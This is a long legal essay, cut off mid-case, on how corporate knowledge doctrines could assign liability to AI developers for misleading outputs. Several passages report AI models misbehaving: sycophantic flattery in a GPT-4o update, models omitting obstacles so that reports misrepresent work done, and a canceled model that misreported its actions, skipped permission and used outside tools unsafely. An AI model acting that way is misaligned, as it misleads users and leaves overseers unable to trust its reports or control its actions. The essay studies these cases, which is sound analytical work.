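# How legal doctrines of organizational knowledge could assign responsibility for misleading AI outputs

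## How the law decides what a company knows

Organizational knowledge, in law, is what a court treats a company as knowing, as distinct from what any one person inside it knows. A company can sign contracts, pay damages and plead guilty to crimes, but it has no mind. Lord Reid, one of the judges in the House of Lords' *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), put the difficulty this way: a living person has a mind that can know things, intend things or be negligent, and a corporation has none of this and must act through living persons. Judges close the distance with rules of attribution, which treat a person's act or state of mind as the company's own. (Many US courts call the same step imputation.)

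These rules matter for deception because many deception claims depend on the speaker's state of mind. A seller who wrongly says that a used car has never been in a crash may have committed fraud, been careless, or done nothing that a court will remedy, even though the words and the buyer's loss are the same in each case. When the seller is a company with thousands of employees, a court must also decide whose belief counts.

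The question of what a company knows now arises for developers, the companies that train and release AI models, when their models produce misleading outputs, meaning answers that would give a reasonable user a false belief, whatever the cause. In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, Petrin (2026), a corporate law scholar, lists misleading information and defamatory statements from chatbots among the harms that people now allege against AI companies. Petrin observes that corporate liability still rests largely on human acts, knowledge and states of mind. Inside a developer, one team may measure a model's errors, another may train it and a third may describe it to buyers, and the three may never share what they know.

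### The ladder of mental elements

The mental element of a claim or crime, known in criminal law as mens rea, is the state of mind it requires. These requirements range from the least demanding, where a claimant or prosecutor need not prove anything about the defendant's mind, to the most demanding, where a prosecutor must prove a purpose to deceive.

| Mental element | What the other side must prove | A deception claim that uses it |
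|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Nothing about the defendant's mind | Misleading price indication, under the UK's Trade Descriptions Act 1968 |
| Negligence | The defendant took too little care over whether the statement was true | Negligent misrepresentation, a civil claim for losses from relying on careless information |
| Recklessness | The defendant did not care whether the statement was true | Civil fraud, in England and in many US courts |
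| Knowledge | The defendant knew that the statement was false | False statement to a US federal agency |
| Intent | The defendant meant to deceive | Wire fraud, the US crime of scheming to obtain money or property by deception over electronic communications |

A shop committed the price offense in *Tesco* by giving any indication likely to make customers think that goods cost less than they did, whatever anyone in the shop believed. Negligence adds a standard of care, which a court applies by comparing the defendant with a reasonably careful person, so a defendant who sincerely believed the statement can still lose.

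Recklessness is the first standard that requires a court to examine someone's state of mind. The House of Lords settled the English definition of fraud in *Derry v Peek* (1889), holding that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it, or is careless whether it is true or false. An honest belief defeats the claim, even if it is foolish. US lawyers call the mental element of fraud scienter. Criminal recklessness can be even harder to prove against a company. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a practitioner's guide to criminal liability for generative AI, describes Indiana's prosecution of Ford for reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. Prosecutors argued that executives knew of the design flaw and disregarded it to save money, but the jury acquitted Ford.

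In most US criminal statutes, knowledge means awareness of the facts that make the conduct criminal, so defendants can act knowingly without realizing they are breaking the law. Some statutes, including the federal false-statement statute, also require willfulness, which adds an intent to do something the law forbids.

A claimant can therefore win under the two lowest standards of liability, those below recklessness, without proving that anyone in the company had a guilty mind. For recklessness and above, someone must have had one, and a rule of attribution must connect that person's state of mind to the company.

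### Statements about a model and statements by a model

A deception claim against a developer can concern a statement about the model or a statement by the model. Statements about the model are the developer's own, such as those in an advertisement, a published safety report or a reply to a regulator. A person chose the words, so a court can ask what that person believed. Statements by the model are the answers that users receive. Nobody at the developer chose those words, and usually nobody there reads them. Some contain hallucinations, which are false statements that the model presents as fact.

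The difference matters because attribution starts from a person. Petrin notes that existing law generally allows only humans and legal entities to act as agents, and that a computer program is at most an instrument through which somebody else acts. Slabe (2026) argues in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that an AI can act but has no state of mind, and that liability generally requires both an act and a state of mind. A court looking for knowledge behind a chatbot's answer must therefore look among the people who built and released the chatbot. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed treating a company's AI much as the law treats an employee, so that the AI's conduct would count as the company's. Petrin sees no sign that courts or legislatures are moving toward this.

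### The US rule: any employee, on the job

In the United States, the ordinary rule is respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". A company is liable for what its employees do within their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. The rule developed in tort law, the law of civil wrongs. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909), the US Supreme Court extended it to federal criminal law.

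The case concerned rebates on sugar shipped from New York to Detroit. The railroad's published rate was 23 cents per 100 pounds for most of the period, but its general traffic manager and assistant traffic manager agreed by letter that one Detroit dealer would in effect pay 18 cents, so that the dealer would not ship by water instead. The sugar companies paid the full rate and the railroad refunded the difference. A federal statute, the Elkins Act, prohibited such rebates. A jury convicted both the assistant traffic manager and the railroad on six counts, and the trial court fined the railroad $108,000.

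The railroad objected that its board and shareholders had authorized no crime, and that a fine would punish innocent shareholders. The Court rejected this. Civil courts already held companies responsible for what agents did in the course of their employment, even against express orders, and the Court said it was going "only a step farther". The two managers had authority to set rates, so the company could be held responsible for their "knowledge and purposes" in setting them. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, a statute aimed at companies would punish only the individuals who acted for them, while the companies kept the profits.

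The decision was narrower than its reputation suggests. As Thomas recounts in *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad—Worse, It's Too Narrow* (2021), Congress had written the attribution rule into the Elkins Act, and the Court was largely applying the statute. Lower courts then extended the rule to statutes that had no such provision, and by 1943 the Supreme Court regarded the matter as settled. The benefit requirement has meanwhile weakened. Courts now tend to consider whether the company could have gained from the employee's conduct, and seldom consider whether it actually gained.

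In civil deception cases, courts can go further and hold a company liable even when its agent lied for his own profit. In *Gleason v. Seaboard Air Line Railway* (1929), a railway agent seeking to enrich himself forged a draft (a written demand for payment) and a shipping document. He then sent a customer a false notice that the customer's goods had arrived, and the customer relied on it and paid the draft. The US Supreme Court held the railway liable for the deceit because the agent's job included giving such notices.

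Rank made no difference in any of this. A clerk's fraud can be the company's fraud, provided that the clerk committed one.

### The English rule: the directing mind, and now the senior manager

English criminal law starts from a much smaller group of people. Its traditional test comes from a 1915 shipping case, in which Viscount Haldane spoke of a company's "directing mind". *Tesco* shows how few people met that description.

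In September 1969 a Tesco supermarket in Northwich displayed a poster offering Radiant washing powder at 2 shillings and 11 pence, a shilling below the normal price. The special packs had run out, and the evening before, an assistant had filled the shelf with full-price packs without telling the store manager. The manager wrote "all special offers O.K." in the daily record without checking. A pensioner who could find only full-price packs paid the extra shilling and complained, and magistrates fined Tesco £25.

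The offense was one of strict liability, so the prosecution did not have to prove that Tesco knew anything. But Tesco had a defense if the offense was due to "another person" and the company itself had taken all reasonable precautions, so the court had to decide who counted as the company. The House of Lords held that the manager, who had some 60 staff, was another person. According to Lord Reid, the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers speak and act as the company. Their subordinates do not, even when they exercise some discretion, unless the board has delegated part of its own functions to them with full freedom to act without instructions. Tesco's board had kept supervision of the stores for itself, through a chain of inspectors, controllers and regional directors, and the Lords quashed the conviction.

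In practice, only a small number of directors and senior managers count as a company's directing mind, according to *Corporate criminal liability*, a summary by the Law Commission, the official body that reviews English law. Even the most senior executives can fall outside this group. When the Serious Fraud Office charged Barclays with fraud over its 2008 fundraising, the High Court ruled that the bank's chief executive and chief financial officer were not its directing mind. According to Fieldfisher's *Reform of the law on corporate criminal liability*, this was because neither had authority to bind the bank on the issue in question.

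A New Zealand appeal to the Privy Council, *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), had offered a way around the directing mind test. Koo, the chief investment officer of the Hong Kong fund manager Meridian, and a colleague used funds under its management to finance a takeover attempt. This briefly made Meridian a substantial shareholder in the target, and New Zealand law required a company that knew it held such a stake to give notice. Meridian gave none, and its board and managing director did not know it held the shares. The Privy Council still attributed Koo's knowledge to Meridian, whether or not he was its directing mind.

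Lord Hoffmann, writing for the Privy Council, said that there is no such thing as the company as such, "only the applicable rules". A court starts with the company's constitution, company law and the ordinary rules of agency. If, exceptionally, those would defeat a statute's purpose, the court works out whose knowledge the legislature meant to count. For a duty to disclose shareholdings, it was the knowledge of the person who bought the shares with the company's authority. A lecture published by Lincoln's Inn (2018) describes the opinion as displacing Haldane's phrase as the standard formulation. In criminal cases, the phrase was far from fully displaced. The High Court refused prosecutors' request for a special rule of attribution against Barclays, and the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Corporate Prosecutions*, cites that ruling as confirming *Tesco*.

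Parliament then changed the law with section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which made a company guilty of fraud and certain other economic crimes when a senior manager committed them while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (Horder, 2025) describes the Act as Parliament's first significant change to the common-law principles of corporate criminal liability. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 repealed section 196 and, from June 29, 2026, extended the senior-manager rule to every criminal offense in the United Kingdom.

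Under both Acts, a senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in deciding how to run the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities, or in actually running them. Benson, Good and colleagues (2026), in *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026*, expect that definition to cover heads of divisions and regional leaders. The manager doesn't need authority to commit a crime, as long as the act is of a type that belongs to the job, as when a chief financial officer makes a false statement about the accounts. The company need not have benefited. Good compliance procedures are no defense, though they are for the 2023 Act's separate offense of failing to prevent fraud. The rules also cover companies incorporated abroad, but exempt some conduct that takes place wholly outside the UK.

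Nobody yet knows how far down a hierarchy the definition extends. As of February 2026, Clifford Chance's *Major changes to corporate criminal liability in the UK* (2026) had identified no publicized case under the 2023 version.

These rules apply to crimes, and English civil law is more generous to claimants. An employer can be vicariously liable for an ordinary employee's wrong, including deceit, without any finding that the employee was the company's directing mind. A customer suing for fraud in England is therefore in much the same position as one suing in the United States.

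### What both routes require

The US and English rules differ on whose acts and knowledge are attributed to a company, but both require such a person to have committed the whole wrong, including its mental element. The traffic managers in *New York Central* knew the published rate and agreed to undercut it. The railway agent in *Gleason* sent the notice knowing it was false. Koo bought the shares and knew that he had. Section 250 applies only once a senior manager "commits an offence", which requires the manager to have the mental element too.

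Thomas states that in US criminal law, respondeat superior gives a prosecutor nothing to attribute to the company when different employees each supply a different element of the crime. Some US courts have added employees' knowledge together under a separate, disputed doctrine. Thomas also argues that respondeat superior fails in the worst place, because people blame an organization most readily when the wrong was spread through it, and those are the cases in which a search for one guilty employee is most likely to find no one.

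It is uncertain how often this leaves an AI company answerable to no one. Petrin thinks true gaps are probably rare, since a claimant can usually trace harm to some failure in design, testing, warning or supervision. This is a good answer for negligence claims. But Petrin's account also leaves a gap for offenses that require specific intent or knowledge, if nobody behind the AI had it, and many of the serious deception claims have that requirement.

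### The example developer

A hypothetical developer runs a chatbot that gives 50,000 answers a day about medicines. Its evaluation team has found that 2% of those answers contain an invented claim, such as a nonexistent interaction between two drugs. That is 1,000 answers a day, or 365,000 a year. If the errors fall at random, a user who asks 35 questions has about an even chance of receiving at least one such answer.

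Part of training consists of scoring the model's answers and adjusting the model toward those that score well. The training team knows that this score, called the reward, favors confident answers. Support staff have 300 complaints from users about wrong answers, which is fewer than the number of errors the model makes in a single morning if its errors are spread evenly through the day. A marketing writer who knows none of this publishes an advertisement that calls the product "reliable", and none of these people is a senior manager.

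Suppose a customer who paid for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines sues for fraud because it was described as "reliable". US courts often dismiss vague praise as puffery, sales talk that no reasonable buyer takes for fact. Assume this court decides that, for such a product, "reliable" is a claim about accuracy, and finds the claim false.

The writer made the statement on the job and for the company's benefit, so the company would be liable under respondeat superior if the writer had also had a guilty mind. But the writer believed the claim and had seen nothing to cast doubt on it, so was not even reckless. The evaluators knew the figure that made the claim false, but they told customers nothing. Silence is ordinarily fraud only where the silent person had a duty to speak, and the evaluators may never have seen the advertisement. The training team knew of a cause of overconfidence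 but not how often it produced an error. Each support worker knew of some mistakes, which any product has. Since no employee committed fraud, the company is not liable for fraud under respondeat superior.

A criminal case in England fails for the same reason. It would fail even if the head of evaluation were a senior manager, because knowing a damaging fact is not an offense. *Meridian* would help only with a different kind of law. If a statute required developers to notify a regulator once they knew that a medical chatbot's error rate had passed 1%, a court could reasonably count the evaluation team's knowledge as the company's, because the company gave that team the job of measuring errors. The company would break such a law by staying silent, whereas fraud requires someone to make a statement.

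The 1,000 invented claims a day are even harder to fit under these rules. No employee made them, and the evaluators know the rate but not which of today's answers are false.

The customer has a better chance with a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which doesn't require proof that anyone at the company knew anything, though it applies only where the law recognizes a duty of care toward that customer. The claim could rest on the company's failure to have someone check the word "reliable" against its own test results before publication. A strict liability offense would require proof of neither knowledge nor negligence.

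The result for fraud would change if the writer read the evaluation team's report before publishing. Suppose an evaluator emails the writer the 2% figure on Monday, and the advertisement appears on Tuesday with the word unchanged. The same person now has the knowledge and makes the statement. If a court finds that the writer no longer believed the claim, or did not care whether it was true, a US company is liable for the fraud, however junior the writer is and even if company policy prohibited unsupported claims. Wire fraud would still require proof that the writer meant to deceive customers for money.

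In an English civil claim, the same email would be enough. In an English criminal case, it would have to reach someone more senior, such as a head of product who reads the figure and dishonestly approves the word anyway. England's offense of fraud by false representation covers a person who knows that a statement is or might be untrue or misleading, and who intends to use it to make a gain or cause a loss.

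The chatbot and its users are the same in both versions. Under attribution from one person, then, a developer is safer from a fraud claim if its test results never reach the people who write its advertisements than if it circulates them, at least if nobody arranged this on purpose.

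## What AI developers know about misleading outputs, and who inside them knows it

In the invented developer described above, four different groups had the test results, training choices, complaints and advertising. Real developers divide the work in much the same way. The fullest public record comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which has published accounts of its own failures and whose staff have talked to reporters. This does not mean that its models mislead people more than its rivals' models do.

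Knowledge about misleading outputs can arise at five stages.

| Stage | Who holds the knowledge | What they can know | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Researchers and engineers who choose the data and rewards | Which habits the rewards encourage | Training settings, research papers |
| Evaluation | Test teams, expert testers, outside evaluators | Error rates on chosen questions, or a sense that something is wrong | Test results, testers' notes, published safety reports |
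| Release decision | Heads of product and safety, executives | A summary of the results and any objections that reached them | Launch approvals, memos, chat messages |
| User reports | Support staff, investigators, sometimes executives | Particular bad answers | Complaints, ratings, stored conversations |
| Marketing | Writers, and executives who post about the product | Whatever colleagues have told them | Launch pages, advertisements, posts |

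### Training: why models guess

Developers train a language model in two steps. In pretraining, the model learns the patterns of a very large body of text. The second step, post-training, includes the scoring and adjusting that the invented developer's training team did. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company scores answers partly on whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Staff choose these criteria and how much each one counts. They know what they have rewarded, but they can be wrong about what the model will learn from it.

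Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that pretraining and post-training both contribute to hallucinations. They asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) links the errors a pretrained model writes to how well it can recognize true statements. A model assigns a probability to every statement it might write, so one can use it as a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model finds it likely enough. The paper proves that the model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in judging, minus some correction terms that are usually small. For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, the model has no basis for judging unless it has seen the fact often enough. If 20% of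 the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the text is true. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) made a simpler version of this argument.

Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to because developers want their models to do well on benchmarks, the standard tests used to rank them, and most benchmarks reward guessing. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

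Suppose a benchmark asks two models for 3,650 birthdays, and neither has the information to answer. The first always answers "I don't know" and scores zero. The second gives random dates, gets about 10 right and ranks higher, despite presenting about 3,640 false birthdays as fact. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a passable answer containing a hallucination.

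"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes a penalty for wrong answers on tests. The test would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*. A correct answer would earn one point, a mistake would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and declining to answer would score zero. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its average score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses nine points, so a model with an 80% chance of being right would lose a point on average by answering, and one with a 95% chance would gain half a point.

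"Why Language Models Hallucinate" is useful but limited evidence of what a developer knows. Three of its four authors gave OpenAI as their affiliation, so by September 2025 people at OpenAI understood one reason why models state falsehoods with confidence. The paper also rejects the claim that hallucination is unavoidable, because a system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, although few people would find it useful. But the paper is about the field's tests in general, and doesn't include how OpenAI scored any particular product in training or whether the people who trained that product agreed with the argument.

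### Evaluation: rates, and the documents that report them

Outside firms now measure guessing directly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported in November that, at maximum effort, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a "hallucination rate" of 59% on the firm's test of factual knowledge, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%.

The firm calculates these percentages only from the questions a model did not answer correctly, as the share on which it guessed instead of declining. A model that answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly and had a 59% rate would give about 24 false answers and decline the other 16. With a 10% rate, it would give only four false answers. The rate does not describe ordinary use, because the firm removes questions that have become too easy. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest share of correct answers among all models,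 so a model can answer many questions correctly and still guess when it should decline.

The firm publishes these rates, so a developer whose model guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer will have trouble claiming that nobody there knew that it did so. The developer could still argue that a model which declines to answer more often is less useful, or that the test doesn't resemble its customers' questions. The incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe has also weakened a little. On this test, avoiding hallucination counts for 5% of the overall ranking by Artificial Analysis (2026), and accuracy counts for 10%.

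Developers publish some of their own measurements in system cards, which are public reports on how a model performed in tests before or around its release. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, the site that hosts its cards, lists "the risks we measure" among their contents. The cards regularly cover hallucination and deception. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has a section on each, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers hallucinations in cases that users had flagged, which suggests that at least some complaints reach the people who test models. The later card also covers evaluations by the UK government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an outside testing group, so some of what a developer knows about its model is also in files that it doesn't control.

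A system card is strong evidence that the company knew the results in it. Someone ran the tests, others wrote up the results, and the company published them under its own name, so a claimant doesn't have to find a particular employee who knew them. But these results usually measure how often a model misbehaved under test conditions, and they can't identify the false answer that a particular customer received months later.

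OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reported that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user who receives a finished-looking report from such a model may believe that it read a document it never opened. OpenAI said that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The company knew of the tendency when it released the models, and it also told the public.

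The relevant section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is titled "Blocker Deception", which a jury might find damaging. But engineers use "deception" for a kind of model behavior, and can do so without implying that anyone at the company wanted to fool users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented release decision concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic answer can mislead as badly as a hallucination, for instance by telling someone that a hopeless business plan is promising.

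In early 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. Engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then gave those to some of its users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to different versions of a product. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day.

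OpenAI likewise reports that the automated tests generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The doubts came from staff whose job was to talk with the model and judge its manner, which the company calls a "vibe check". According to OpenAI, some of them said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing.

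The Times' account is less favorable to the company. A member of the Model Behavior team, which handled ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off. The model was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up an internal Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem.

The two versions may be compatible, since colleagues can discuss a problem in a chat channel without recording it as a formal test finding. OpenAI acknowledges that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Which version is accurate would still matter in court, because a tester who finds the tone odd knows much less than one who has written that the model flatters people. The dated Slack messages would probably settle the question.

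OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It had research under way on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made that work part of its launch checks. Its rival Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. (A company that doesn't measure a problem has less to know about it, an incentive that the law on willful blindness tries to counter.)

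The testers' doubts reached the people who decided. OpenAI says it had to choose whether to hold back a model with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the model because of positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Neither account names the person who made the final decision, which would be among the first facts a court would have to establish in applying respondeat superior or the English senior-manager rule.

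The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that day on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users complained at once. One jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI says that by Sunday it was clear the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, they began returning all users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

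OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to a combination of changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that the model had come to favor answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

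Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and it is possible that nobody at OpenAI knew before the launch how strongly the combined changes would push the model toward flattery. The testers had noticed a symptom, and the engineers knew which changes they had made. In the invented developer's case, by contrast, the damaging facts all exist somewhere in the company, but nobody has put them together.

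From Sunday, OpenAI knew that its model was sycophantic, and the model went on answering people until the rollback was complete. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company went back to a version from late March, known as GG, because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI told users that they now had a version with "more balanced" behavior, which could be true as a comparison even if GG also flattered people. For a claimant, the return to GG is better evidence of knowledge than anything that happened before the launch, because by then Altman had described the fault in public.

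### What users report, and what they don't

Some warnings had arrived before the April update. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the messages to several lieutenants and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times that this put the new behavior "on our radar".

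Most of these people weren't complaining, which is a general weakness of user reports as a record of misleading outputs. Someone who believes a false answer has no reason to object to it, and someone who has been flattered may press the thumbs-up button. The ratings OpenAI collected included this kind of approval, and the company used them in training. A developer's records can therefore show that users were satisfied with conversations in which the model misled them.

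Stored conversations contain better evidence, but developers have to look for it. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. After August 2025 a safety team analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. That figure measures users' condition, not the accuracy of the answers they received, but it shows how a company can measure how common a problem is by analyzing conversations that nobody had read.

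### A release that test results stopped

Before the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, and poor results did not directly block a launch. In its May 2025 account of the episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch.

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) in the Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about which actions it had and hadn't taken. It was also worse at asking permission before going ahead with tasks, and at times used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. The model was better than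 earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, and *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quoted the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

Here the route from test to decision is much easier to trace than in April 2025. Researchers raised concerns during internal testing, and a named senior manager explained the result in public. OpenAI could cite the decision as evidence of good faith, since it gave up a more capable product because that product misreported its own work. A claimant suing over a different model could reply that the company measures this kind of dishonesty before launch and can act on the results, so releasing a model with poor scores is a choice. The claimant could make that argument about GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released two months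 later with worse results on the two tests about obstacles. The comparison is limited, because OpenAI has said those models otherwise did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market.

### Marketing: who has read the test results

Launch announcements make claims about a model, so their writers' beliefs matter. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called the model of that name "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and praised its "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment" in professional work. The model's system card, dated September 3, 2026, has separate sections on hallucinations and deceptive interactions with users.

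These documents don't necessarily conflict. Calling the model "unmatched" compares it with others but doesn't imply that it is free of errors. Some of the company's test results also supported the praise. OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it still drew some, and an unqualified claim that the model was "reliable" would be harder to reconcile with the card.

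A public system card also makes it harder for a marketing writer to plausibly deny knowing the test results. The invented developer's writer could see the 2% figure only if a colleague sent it, but a writer whose employer publishes its test results could look them up in minutes. Failing to do so may be careless, but fraud depends on what the writer believed, and a published card doesn't prove that the writer opened it. Similarly, neither OpenAI's account nor the Times' establishes whether Altman had heard about the testers' doubts when he wrote his post about GPT-4o's improved personality.

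ChatGPT's website also carried a small warning that ChatGPT "can make mistakes". This proves that OpenAI knew its product was fallible and told users so, but the warning was too general to show how often the mistakes occur or which subjects they affect.

### Awareness of a tendency and a wish to deceive

Records like these can prove that people at a developer knew about a general pattern, such as how often a model guesses or its tendency to flatter. The legal weight this knowledge deserves in a customer's lawsuit over one false answer is disputed. A wish to deceive is much harder to find in the records. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists without anyone wanting it, because developers want high scores and the scoring rewards guessing, which produces false statements. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy before the April update, and the company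 withdrew that update within days, which suggests it had not planned the flattery.

There is evidence that OpenAI wanted to keep users coming back. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT was an important measure, and HH did well on it. In October 2025, Turley told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. But most consumer businesses want customers to return. To prove fraud, a claimant would have to show that someone wanted users to believe false things, or at least knew that they would and didn't care, because false beliefs were good for business.

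An email could show that someone at an AI developer knew its model misled users. In it, a product manager who had read a report on how many of the model's confident answers are false might reject a change that makes the model admit uncertainty, because people come back more often when it sounds sure. The closest example in the public record is the decision to launch HH despite testers' doubts. The people who made that decision had been warned that the model felt off, but they had no measurement of how often it misled anyone.

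## Adding together what several employees know

Under respondeat superior, the developer of the medical chatbot escaped liability for fraud because no single employee both knew the damaging facts and made the claim. The collective knowledge doctrine removes part of that difficulty by treating a company as knowing everything its employees know within their jobs, even if those employees have never spoken to each other. US courts developed it in criminal cases about federal regulations, and the early defendants were mostly trucking companies.

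### The trucking cases

Federal law required trucking companies to keep certain records and made it a crime to knowingly and willfully keep false ones. In *Inland Freight Lines v. United States* (1951), decided by the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, a company's drivers' logs and other reports had never reached the same employee. Later courts cite the case for the proposition that this does not excuse a company. But Inland Freight won that appeal, because the trial judge had told the jury that negligence, or a failure to check certain documents, could amount to knowing and willful wrongdoing. When the case came back in 1953, the Tenth Circuit explained that it had ordered a new trial solely because of that error. The second trial ended in a conviction on three counts.

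Twenty years later, a federal judge in Minnesota faced the same excuse in *United States v. Sawyer Transport, Inc* (1971). One employee knew of the false logs, another knew other facts, and neither knew what the other knew. The judge held that the company knew everything the two employees knew. He also found that the company acted willfully because it let the false logs continue, "particularly so" because a government employee had already warned it. An appeals court affirmed the next year in *United States v. Sawyer Transport Inc* and praised the judge's discernment in acquitting the company on twelve other counts.

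The reasoning is easiest to follow in *United States v. T.I.M.E.-D.C., Inc.*, decided in the Western District of Virginia in 1974. Under a safety regulation, a trucking company could not "require or permit" anyone to drive while too ill to do so safely. T.I.M.E.-D.C. had more than 170 drivers at its terminal in Winchester, Virginia, and absences were costing it money. Around the start of September 1972, it began treating every sick day as unexcused and putting a letter in the driver's file unless the driver produced a doctor's note. The company posted no explanation of the policy and relied on word of mouth. Witnesses disagreed about whether the dispatcher had told drivers that a note would cancel the letter.

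On September 8, a driver named Nail hurt his back, and his wife called in sick for him. When Nail learned about the letter, he asked to work his shift after all and drove to Baltimore and back. On October 21, the wife of a driver named Brown reported that he had an ear infection. After she heard about the letter, Brown also decided to drive. He set off for Knoxville, stopped after 110 miles, vomited and ended up in an emergency room.

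The same dispatcher took the calls in both cases, but the judge convicted the company only for Brown's trip, with a penalty of $100. The difference was that by October the drivers' union had filed a grievance about the letters, so the company had notice that they worried drivers enough to keep a sick man at work. It also knew, through the dispatcher, that Brown was ill. The judge held that a company cannot plead innocence by arguing that no single employee had all the information and "comprehended its full import".

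Besides adding facts together, the judge treated the company as having drawn the conclusion that one well-informed person would have drawn, although perhaps nobody had drawn it. He relied on earlier cases in which courts treated a company as knowing about a violation if it had the means to detect it. That is close to constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to a party that should have known something. The standard for willfulness was also low. Because the regulation did not concern conduct that is wrong in itself, the government had to prove only that the company intentionally disregarded the rule or was plainly indifferent to it.

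### Thirty-one withdrawals

The doctrine is best known from *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), in which the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the bank's 31 felony convictions arising from one customer's visits to one branch.

On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, the customer, James McDonough, handed a teller two to four checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in cash in one lump sum. Federal rules required banks to report any cash transaction above $10,000 within 15 days. The Bank of New England reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. A willful failure to report was a felony if it was part of a pattern involving more than $100,000 in a year.

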